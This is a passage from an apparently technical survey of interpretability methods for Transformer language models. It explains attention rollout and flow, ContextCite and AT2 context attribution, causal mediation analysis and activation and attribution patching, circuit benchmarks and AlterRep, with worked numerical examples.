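Rearranging the formula for $A$ gives the raw weights, $W=2A-I$. In the top layer, the first token's attention weights are 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on the second token, so a viewer such as BertViz would draw the thicker line to the second token.

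For rollout, the first row of $A_2A_1$ is

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.3=0.51\qquad 0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.7=0.49$$

For attention flow, two routes connect the top position to each input token, one through each middle position. The routes to the first token carry min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6 and min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3, so the maximum flow is 0.9. The routes to the second token carry min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 and min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3, so the maximum flow is 0.7.

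| Score for the top-layer position of the first token | First input token | Second input token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, top layer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| With the residual connection, top layer only | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Rollout | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Maximum flow | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Maximum flow, rescaled to sum to one | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The raw weights favour the second token, while rollout and flow slightly favour the first. The residual connection accounts for most of the reversal, and mixing in the first layer then brings the two scores closer. The flows add up to 1.6 because the algorithm computes each one separately and can use the same pipe for both tokens. For the same reason, flow is less selective in longer texts, where it tends to spread high scores over a group of tokens.

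### Predicting the number of a verb

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where the important word is known in advance. The model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a six-layer Transformer with eight heads per layer, and it was right 96% of the time. The model made its prediction from the final vector of an extra classification token, so they traced that token's attention.

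Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with two saliency methods. One uses gradients, and the other, blank-out, is a form of occlusion that replaces each token with a placeholder for unknown words. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The first three columns come from 2,000 sentences. The last comes from 100 film review sentences and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and there they compared the scores only with the gradient method.

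| Method | Small model, layer 1, blank-out | Small model, layer 6, blank-out | Small model, layer 6, gradients | DistilBERT, layer 6, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the final layer of the small model, rollout and flow agreed with blank-out far better than raw attention did. Raw attention agreed least in the middle layers, with a correlation of −0.11 at layer 3. Above that layer its weights were almost uniform, as one would expect if the vectors had come to contain similar information.

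In the first column, raw weights in layer 1, where each position still represents a single word, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. At that layer, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the residual connection, which raises the classification token's weight on itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The drop in correlation from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come from the rank of that one token, so the correlations seem quite sensitive to how one handles it.

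The results were much weaker on DistilBERT, where rollout and flow barely improved on raw attention and none of the three agreed much with the gradients. Success on a small model trained for one grammatical task may therefore be weak evidence that the methods work on larger models trained on general text.

### Saliency as the yardstick

These correlations measure how well rollout and flow reproduce saliency scores, so Bastings and Filippova's objection applies again, because a developer who trusts those scores could use them directly. Rollout takes much less compute than blank-out on long texts, but hardly less than gradients. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because the DistilBERT gradients may have been as unfaithful as the attention scores.

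Abnar and Zuidema test a few of their examples more directly by changing a word. In one sentence, the model wrongly predicted the verb's number, and both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Replacing this noun with a singular one reversed the prediction, so the methods had identified a word that mattered. In a sentence that the model got right, both the subject, "article", and a distracting noun, "systems", got high scores. Changing "article" to "articles" reversed the prediction here too. A user could not have known from the scores alone which of the two words decided the outcome.

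Rollout and flow are more useful for tracing how information reaches a particular position as it passes through the layers, which input saliency does not address. Abnar and Zuidema masked the pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about his/her book" and traced BERT's attention from the gap to "author" and "Sara". Rollout and flow were consistent with the pronoun to which BERT gave the higher probability, while raw attention varied from layer to layer. In a second sentence, about Mary and John, only flow matched BERT's prediction, but two sentences are too few to establish which method is better.

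All of these models read the whole text at once. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in GPT-type models, where tokens can't draw on later ones, both methods would favour the start of the text unless the user corrects for it. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. Suppose that every later token gives 57% of its attention to the first token in each layer, the average that Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2 small. Each multiplication in rollout then leaves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.715 of the remaining share on other tokens. After 12 layers, rollout would assign about 98% to the first token and 0.715¹², or about 2%, to the rest of the text.

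### A separate map for each answer

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, raised a different objection. Rollout depends only on the attention weights, so it gives the same map whichever label the user asks about. For a review that praises the cast and complains about the plot, it would highlight the same words for "positive" and "negative". Rollout also can't distinguish a word that supports a label from one that counts against it, and Chefer and colleagues found that it often highlights irrelevant tokens.

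One alternative to attention rollout keeps the multiplication through the layers but replaces the attention weights. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen label and passes it back through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 of the unit's relevance.

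Residual connections cause trouble for this scheme. If one branch contributes 101 and the other −100, the sum is 1, and the proportional rule assigns relevances of 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two branches by their absolute size, which gives each about 0.5 in this case. They then compute, for each block $b$,

$$\bar{A}^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}$$

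and multiply the matrices of all blocks together, as in rollout. $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance that reaches each attention weight, and $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry, the plus sign keeps only the positive products, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. Because both the gradient and the relevance depend on the label, so does the map.

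Most of their evidence comes from images. They masked pixels in ImageNet photographs, starting with those each method scored highest, and measured how well a Transformer still recognised the pictures. The better the map, the faster accuracy should fall. Averaged over the masking steps, accuracy was 17.0% with their map, 20.1% with rollout and 24.0% with raw attention. A version of their map that used only the block closest to the output reached 18.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the gradients and relevances, and following them through all the layers lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

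For text, they used BERT and film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the label. Their method matched these passages better than the alternatives did, whether they took the 10 or the 80 highest-scoring tokens. This tests plausibility. The image experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness, but it does not show that the method is faithful on text. They did not test attention flow, because it was too slow.

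*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) applies a related idea to models that generate text. Its method, Grad-ELLM, scores each input token's contribution to a particular next token by multiplying an attention-based weight, the input token's value vector and the gradient of the next token's logit. An attention sink with a tiny value vector should therefore get a low score.

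Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an existing test of faithfulness. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and checks how closely the model's prediction matches the original. A method that gives every token a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of the text, so it does well without identifying which tokens matter. Their correction raises all scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average from 0.53 to 0.7. In the corrected test on Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well when high-scoring tokens were removed, but no method was consistently best when they were kept and the rest removed.

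### ContextCite: removing sentences at random

People now often give a language model several documents and ask a question about them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, asked which sentences of such a context lead the model to make a particular statement. They define influence by removal, as occlusion does, but remove many sentences at once. In each trial, every sentence has a 50% chance of staying. The program records the probability $p$ that the model still assigns to its original statement, and fits a linear formula to the results:

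$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ becomes the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of trials low. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98 trials.

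Random removal also helps with overdetermination, as in the review that contained both "great" and "superb". A quarter of the trials remove both words, which reveals their influence. A linear fit to the score itself gives each word a weight of ½, where occlusion gave zero. The fit is still wrong about individual cases, since it predicts 1.25 with both words present, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, while the true scores are 1, 1 and 0.

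Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried plain attention, averaged over all heads and layers. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a user could not rely on it for a new model. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces malicious or false texts planted in a context, also reports that simple averaging gives worse results. ContextCite ranked a planted instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, but it requires at least 32 further runs of the model for every new statement.

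### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced this computation by returning to attention weights. They suspected that averaging fails because only some heads are informative. In one example, they gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game, and it generated a statement that a kicker had scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to unrelated words.

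Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the statement. All coefficients start out equal, which is the same as plain averaging. Training then adjusts them so that the scores predict what happens when the researchers remove random parts of the context. ContextCite learns new weights for each statement, whereas AT2 learns one set of coefficients for a model and reuses it on new texts.

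Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a statement takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the program must recompute attention weights that the model did not store. After roughly 2,000 statements, the total compute, including training, is lower than ContextCite's at 32 runs per statement. Users of some models can skip training, because the AT2 package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, links to trained coefficients.

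Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on 400 examples from each of several datasets. They measured how much the probability of a statement fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat both averaged attention and gradients throughout, and performed about as well as ContextCite did when it used many removals. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task.

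They also used the scores to shorten contexts. HotpotQA questions come with several passages, of which only two are needed. Keeping only the passages AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers more than ContextCite's procedure with 32 removals did.

AT2 therefore gives attention weights a clear meaning as predictors of the effect of removing parts of the text. This doesn't settle the dispute over attention as explanation, because counterfactual tests determine which heads to use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limits. The formula adds up separate contributions, so it misses interactions between parts of the text. It also has a version of rollout's problem with labels. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention at that point serves both predictions, and AT2 can't separate the reasons for each.

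The mixing problem also arises in generated text. A model may draw on the prompt early in its answer and then rely on what it has already written, so a method that links the last sentence directly to the prompt can miss the prompt's indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through the intermediate text. On two datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 faithfulness comparisons, by 11% on average.

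### Facts that the model learned in training

Removing a passage has little effect if the model can give the same answer without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. A model that learned this fact in training will give the right answer with or without the page, so the page gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

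Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other methods by fine-tuning models on documents and comparing how each method ranked the same passages before and after. Agreement scores for Llama 3 8B were between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33. The measure gives most weight to the top of the list. They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the context repeats what the model has learned.

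That conclusion depends on what the score is for. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to find what causes a model to make a statement, and to give low scores when the model answers from its training. A lower score after fine-tuning is correct by that standard. But it misleads a reader who wants to check the answer against a source, and a program that discards low-scoring passages could delete the evidence.

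A low score also doesn't show whether the passage was irrelevant or repeated something the model had already learned. Trinh and colleagues adapted all four methods to distinguish these cases, but did not succeed. A different edit might work better. If the user changed the documentation page to say that the command did not work, and the model's answer changed accordingly, the user would know that the model uses the page, even though deleting it has no effect.

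## Causal mediation analysis: measuring what a word swap does through each attention head

When Vig changed "She" to "He" in the doctor and nurse prompt, one head's attention changed and so did GPT-2's continuation, but the attention display could not show whether one change caused the other. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of a word swap's effect on the output passes through a given head.

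Causal mediation analysis comes from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, so that they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, and the analysis separates the drug's effect through aspirin from its other effects. In a language model, the word swap corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and a head or neuron to the aspirin. (A neuron here is one entry of a token's vector in one layer.) Researchers can compute the effects directly because they can run the model on both versions of a text, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

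### The total effect of one word

Vig and colleagues' worked example is the prompt "The nurse said that". They measure the model's leaning by a ratio:

$$y=\frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical word})}{p(\text{stereotypical word})}$$

For "nurse", the measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", so a value of 1 means no preference. The next step is to replace "nurse" with "man".

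| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | Ratio y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\text{TE}=\frac{y_{\text{man}}-y_{\text{nurse}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}=\frac{13.1}{0.14}-1\approx 92.6$$

This uses the rounded ratios. The percentages in the table give about 93.8.

The total effect measures more than bias, because "man" is male by definition. A model with no preference after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 13.1 − 1 = 12.1. The ratio of 0.14 for the original prompt is better evidence of a stereotype. Swapping in "man" is useful because it creates a large difference to trace through the model.

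### Direct and indirect effects

Let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ the changed one, and $z(x)$ the state of the chosen mediator when the model reads $x$. Write $y(x,z)$ for the ratio when the model reads $x$ with the mediator set to $z$. The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\text{NDE}=\frac{y(x',z(x))}{y(x,z(x))}-1\qquad\qquad \text{NIE}=\frac{y(x,z(x'))}{y(x,z(x))}-1$$

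To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues change the text but keep the mediator in its original state. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the text unchanged and set only the mediator to the state it would have had after the swap. They average each effect over many texts.

To study attention, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", which describes the nurse, and the anti-stereotypical one is "was screaming", which describes the farmer. The swap changes "she" to "he". The indirect effect of a single head takes four steps:

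1. Run the model on the "she" text and record the ratio.
2. Run it on the "he" text and store the head's attention weights.
3. Run the "she" text again, put the stored weights in place of the head's own, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new ratio.
4. Divide the new ratio by the old one and subtract 1.

Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for "she" and 1.0 for "he", so the total effect is 1. If inserting the head's "he" weights into the "she" text raises the ratio to 0.6, the indirect effect is 0.2. If the "he" text with the head's "she" weights gives a ratio of 0.9, the direct effect is 0.8.

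Jain and Wallace also replaced attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no model had produced the replacements. In causal mediation analysis, the same model computes the replacement weights from an ordinary sentence. Using them with the other sentence is still artificial, because the model would never compute the "he" weights from the "she" sentence.

### What the swaps revealed in GPT-2

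Vig and colleagues studied neurons using 2,873 prompts like the one about the nurse, which they made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. They studied heads using two collections of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. On the profession prompts, the average total effect was 112 for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

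Most reported results for heads exclude sentences where the swap had a negative or weak total effect. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.12 to 0.25. The results therefore show where the effect arises when it occurs, but would overstate how strongly the swap affects the model in general.

The effects are concentrated in a small share of heads and neurons. Vig and colleagues built up a set of heads by adding, at each step, the one that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of replacing all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. For neurons, 4% were enough, more than half of them in the embeddings and the first layer. Many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, so the figure for the whole model is the net of increases and reductions.

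Vig had earlier linked head 10 of layer 5 to pronouns by looking at attention maps. This head was also one of the three with the largest indirect effects, which supports the visual hint. In an example sentence, it attends to the stereotypical person, another attends to the words after that person, and the third attends to the anti-stereotypical person.

Neurons interact much more than attention heads, which mostly don't. The sum of the heads' separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, but the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other. Part of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If 400 neurons each raised the ratio by 1% without interacting, their separate effects would add up to 4.0. Together they would multiply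 the ratio by 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 53.5, for a joint effect of 52.5.

*Direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total.* This held for the top heads separately and for all heads together. In every model but the smallest, more of the effect went through the heads than around them. In a nonlinear model, the effects add up only if changing a head shifts the ratio by the same amount whether the text contains "she" or "he". When Vig and colleagues plotted one shift against the other, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, close to the slope of 1 that equal shifts would give, with moderate scatter (R² = 0.78).

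The attention-head patterns also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text in sequence. Results for BERT and its relatives were mixed. These models have no single natural way to score a two-word continuation, and BERT-Large's effects looked concentrated or spread out depending on the scoring rule.

A saliency method could rank the words of "The nurse said that" with far less work, but it would not rank the attention heads. A plain gradient at "nurse" also doesn't measure the effect of replacing that word with a particular alternative.

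### Activation patching

Researchers now usually call this type of intervention activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a common procedure with three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the model's internal states. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's state restored from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component is probably important for the answer.

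Zhang and Nanda recommend scoring the result by the logit difference, $D=\text{logit}(\text{Paris})-\text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, on a scale set by the first two runs:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the component restores 3/6, or half, of the difference.

This procedure inserts a state from the original text into the changed one, while Vig and colleagues inserted a state from the changed text into the original. The direction matters when either of two heads can produce the answer alone, as either "great" or "superb" can in the review. In that case, only restoring a head in the changed text reveals its influence, because when one head is altered in the original text, the other still produces the answer.

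### How the counterfactual shapes the result

The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Noise produced a clear peak at the feed-forward blocks around layer 16, while swapping words produced hardly any. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

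Zhang and Nanda also studied indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When they corrupted the prompt with noise, one head of GPT-2 small seemed to make the right answer less likely, although earlier research had found that the head helps produce it. The head's usual attention pattern had also largely disappeared. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping words instead.

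The choice of output measure can also cause components to be missed. With swapped names, measuring the logit difference revealed both heads known to work against the right answer. Measuring the probability of that answer revealed only one, because a probability already near zero can hardly fall further.

In *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". If this input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

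Analyses of gender bias in GPT-2 small can differ widely on which heads matter most. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) applied mediation analysis to heads using 5,083 sentences of the form "The nurse said that" in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. The most important heads were mostly in the final layers, not in layers 4 and 5. Two other search methods gave similar results on these sentences, and five heads ranked in the top ten under all three.

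Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice of sentences explains the difference from the earlier study. Their prompts have the model predict a pronoun, while the Winobias sentences require it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. But Chintam and colleagues also replaced the outputs of heads, whereas Vig and colleagues had replaced attention weights, so the sentences may not be the only reason. Either way, one set of swaps is not enough to conclude that GPT-2's gender bias is in the middle layers.

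### Attribution patching: one gradient for all components

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. This is manageable for 144 heads but not for all the neurons of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron states in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let $z$ be a component's state on the original text, $z'$ its state on the changed text, and $y$ the output score. Then

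$$\text{effect}\approx(z'-z)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

with the gradient taken on the original text. Two forward passes supply the states and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component.

Attribution patching is a saliency calculation that compares two states the model computed, whereas gradient×input in effect compares an embedding with zero. If $z$ is the embedding of "nurse" and $z'$ that of "man", the formula estimates the effect of the word swap. If $z$ is a head's output, it estimates the part of the effect that runs through that head. Because each saliency score is for a specific swap, a researcher can check it by making the swap.

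Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect, then patch them from the largest estimate down to measure their exact effects. This exposes overestimates, but a component whose effect was underestimated may rank too low to be patched.

### Where the estimate fails

One cause of such misses is the flat region of the softmax, where gradient×input also fails. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scaled query–key products are 6 and 0. The first token gets an attention weight of 0.998. On the changed text, its product falls to −2 and its weight drops by 0.88 to 0.119. The gradient at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Kramár and colleagues correct the error by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

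Another cause is cancellation, since a component may raise the score directly and lower it through later layers. If the true contributions are 1.00 and −0.90, the effect is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the second contribution by 10% makes it −0.99 and reduces the estimated effect to 0.01. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

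Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network bends the effect, so that corrections near the patched component miss it. They did not include Kramár and colleagues' method in their main comparison. Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\text{effect}\approx(z'-z)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}+\tfrac12\,(z'-z)^{\top}H\,(z'-z)$$

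where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $y$. For $y=z^2$ and a change from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The linear estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, and the second term supplies the missing 4. For large changes, they split the path from $z$ to $z'$ into several steps and apply the correction at each.

The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

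| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction removes nearly all of the error in the first two rows, barely reduces it for factual recall, and increases it for Pythia when applied in a single step. Zhang and Wang replaced a word in the factual prompts with a random token, so more natural swaps might give smaller errors.

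Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher studies. In GPT-2, exact patching ranked one head known to detect repeated words 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first to flag estimates that may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but almost two thirds of its warnings were false alarms.

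Exact patching of a few components can also improve the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On neurons of Google's Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. A component's errors tend to recur across prompts, so averaging does not remove them, but they can be predicted. For factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%.

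### From single components to circuits

Accurate effects for single components may still give a poor account of how they work together. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark therefore compares methods by the circuits they find, where a circuit is a set of components and the connections, or edges, between them. The test keeps the circuit and replaces everything outside it with states from the counterfactual input. The circuit's faithfulness is

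$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and "empty" means that the test has replaced every component. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. Mueller and colleagues average the distance of $f$ from 1 over many circuit sizes, so the best possible score is 0.

Most of the leading methods score edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced the gradient estimate for edges, which avoids a separate run for each edge. A refinement averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs, as the integrated gradients method does. The table shows part of the benchmark's results.

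| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

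Averaging gradients between the two inputs gave the best overall results on the benchmark, though plain attribution patching did better in some cases. The low scores for edge methods support attribution patching as a practical way to find circuits. The poor results for whole components are weak evidence against studying individual heads, partly because the benchmark counts all the outgoing edges of each component in a circuit.

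Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 but much worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues say they used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes so long to run. They also note that both methods measure each edge separately, while the test replaces many edges at once. But measuring edges separately can't be the whole explanation, since a method that learns jointly which edges to remove was not the best either.

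## AlterRep and attribution graphs: changing what the model represents

Activation patching replaces the whole state of a head or neuron, so it can show that a component affects the output but not which information in that state was responsible. In counterfactual probing, researchers instead choose a property, such as whether a word belongs to a certain clause, change how the model's vectors encode it, and measure the effect on the output.

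The method addresses a weakness of ordinary probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's vectors. If a probe can predict from a noun's vector whether the noun is singular, the vector contains that information, but the later layers may ignore it. exBERT's search over vectors had the same weakness.

### How AlterRep edits a vector

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced AlterRep, a method for changing one property in a vector while leaving the rest intact. They tested it on relative clauses, which describe a noun. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause is "the officers love". The verb "is" stands outside the clause, so it agrees with "skater", not the nearer noun "officers". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would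 tend to choose "are".

The method takes five steps:

1. Run BERT on sentences with relative clauses, collect the vectors of words inside and outside the clauses, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier amounts to a direction $w$ in the vector space, and it places a word with vector $h$ inside a clause if $w\cdot h>0$.
2. Remove that direction from every vector and train a new classifier on what is left. Repeating this gives eight directions at right angles to one another.
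3. Take the vector of the target word and split it into its components along the eight directions and a remainder, $h^N$. A linear classifier can no longer predict the property well from the remainder.
4. Give all eight components the sign for "inside" or the sign for "outside", and multiply them by a constant $\alpha$.
5. Put the edited vector back into the same layer and let the model finish.

If each direction $w_i$ has length one, the two edited vectors are

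$$h^{+}=h^N+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8}|w_i\cdot h|\,w_i\qquad\qquad h^{-}=h^N-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8}|w_i\cdot h|\,w_i$$

where $h^+$ encodes "inside the clause" and $h^-$ "outside". Suppose that $w_1\cdot h=-0.5$ and $w_2\cdot h=0.2$. With $\alpha=4$, the value that Ravfogel and colleagues used, these become 2.0 and 0.8 in $h^+$, and −2.0 and −0.8 in $h^-$. All eight classifiers then agree about where the word is.

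Using more directions captures the property more completely but also changes more unrelated information, because later classifiers find directions with a weaker link to the property. BERT-base's vectors have 768 entries, so 768 directions would cover the entire vector.

The training sentences had to separate relative clauses from other features that might occur with them. Ravfogel and colleagues paired sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that "book" was inside a relative clause in the first and outside one in the second. All the verbs were in the past tense, where singular and plural forms look the same. This made it unlikely that the eight directions would also encode verb number. If they had, altering the representation along them would have directly changed the choice between "is" and "are".

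### The verb after a relative clause

In the test sentences, Ravfogel and colleagues masked the verb, edited the vector at the masked position in one layer, and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". Their measure was the probability of error:

$$P(\text{error})=\frac{p(\text{wrong verb})}{p(\text{wrong verb})+p(\text{right verb})}$$

They used 1,750 sentences for each type of clause. The table shows the largest changes in BERT-base, which has 12 layers.

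| Edit | Sentences | Expected effect on errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inside" | The two nouns differ in number | Increase | Up to 14 points more, at layer 7 |
| "Outside" | The two nouns differ in number | Decrease | Up to 2 points less, at layer 6, with overlapping error bars |
| "Outside" | Only those where BERT had favoured the wrong verb | Decrease | Up to 16 points less, at layer 6 |
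| Either | Nouns of the same number, or no relative clause | None | No significant change |
| Random directions | The two nouns differ in number | None | Very small changes that did not fit the predictions |

The small effect in the second row is unsurprising, since the probability of error was only 8% before the edit. The third row is a fairer test of the "outside" edit, which made BERT favour the right verb in up to 30% of cases there.

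The controls make the result convincing, because an edit that simply damaged the vector should also have raised errors with random directions, or in sentences where the clause makes no difference to the verb. With a very large edit ($\alpha=8$), errors did rise slightly in the control sentences, perhaps because the edit had moved the vectors too far from any that BERT normally produces.

The "inside" edit raised BERT's error probability by 14 points, from 8% to about 22%, so BERT on average still favoured the right verb. It may have other ways to find the subject. The edit also changed only one position in one layer, and later layers could still use the unedited vectors of the other words.

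Only edits in layers 5 to 8 increased errors as predicted, although a probe could tell whether a word was inside a clause with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the embeddings. The probe's results alone gave no reason to single out the middle layers. BERT-large showed the same pattern, with effects in layers 12 to 17 of 24. But the lack of an effect in other layers is weaker evidence, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, because the model may use the information in a nonlinear form that their method can't change.

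Directions found with one type of relative clause had similar but smaller effects on sentences with another type, which suggests that BERT represents the different types partly in the same way.

A saliency method could score how much "skater" and "officers" each contribute to BERT's choice of verb, but it could not test whether BERT uses the clause boundary, because no single token represents that boundary.

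### Editing by gradient

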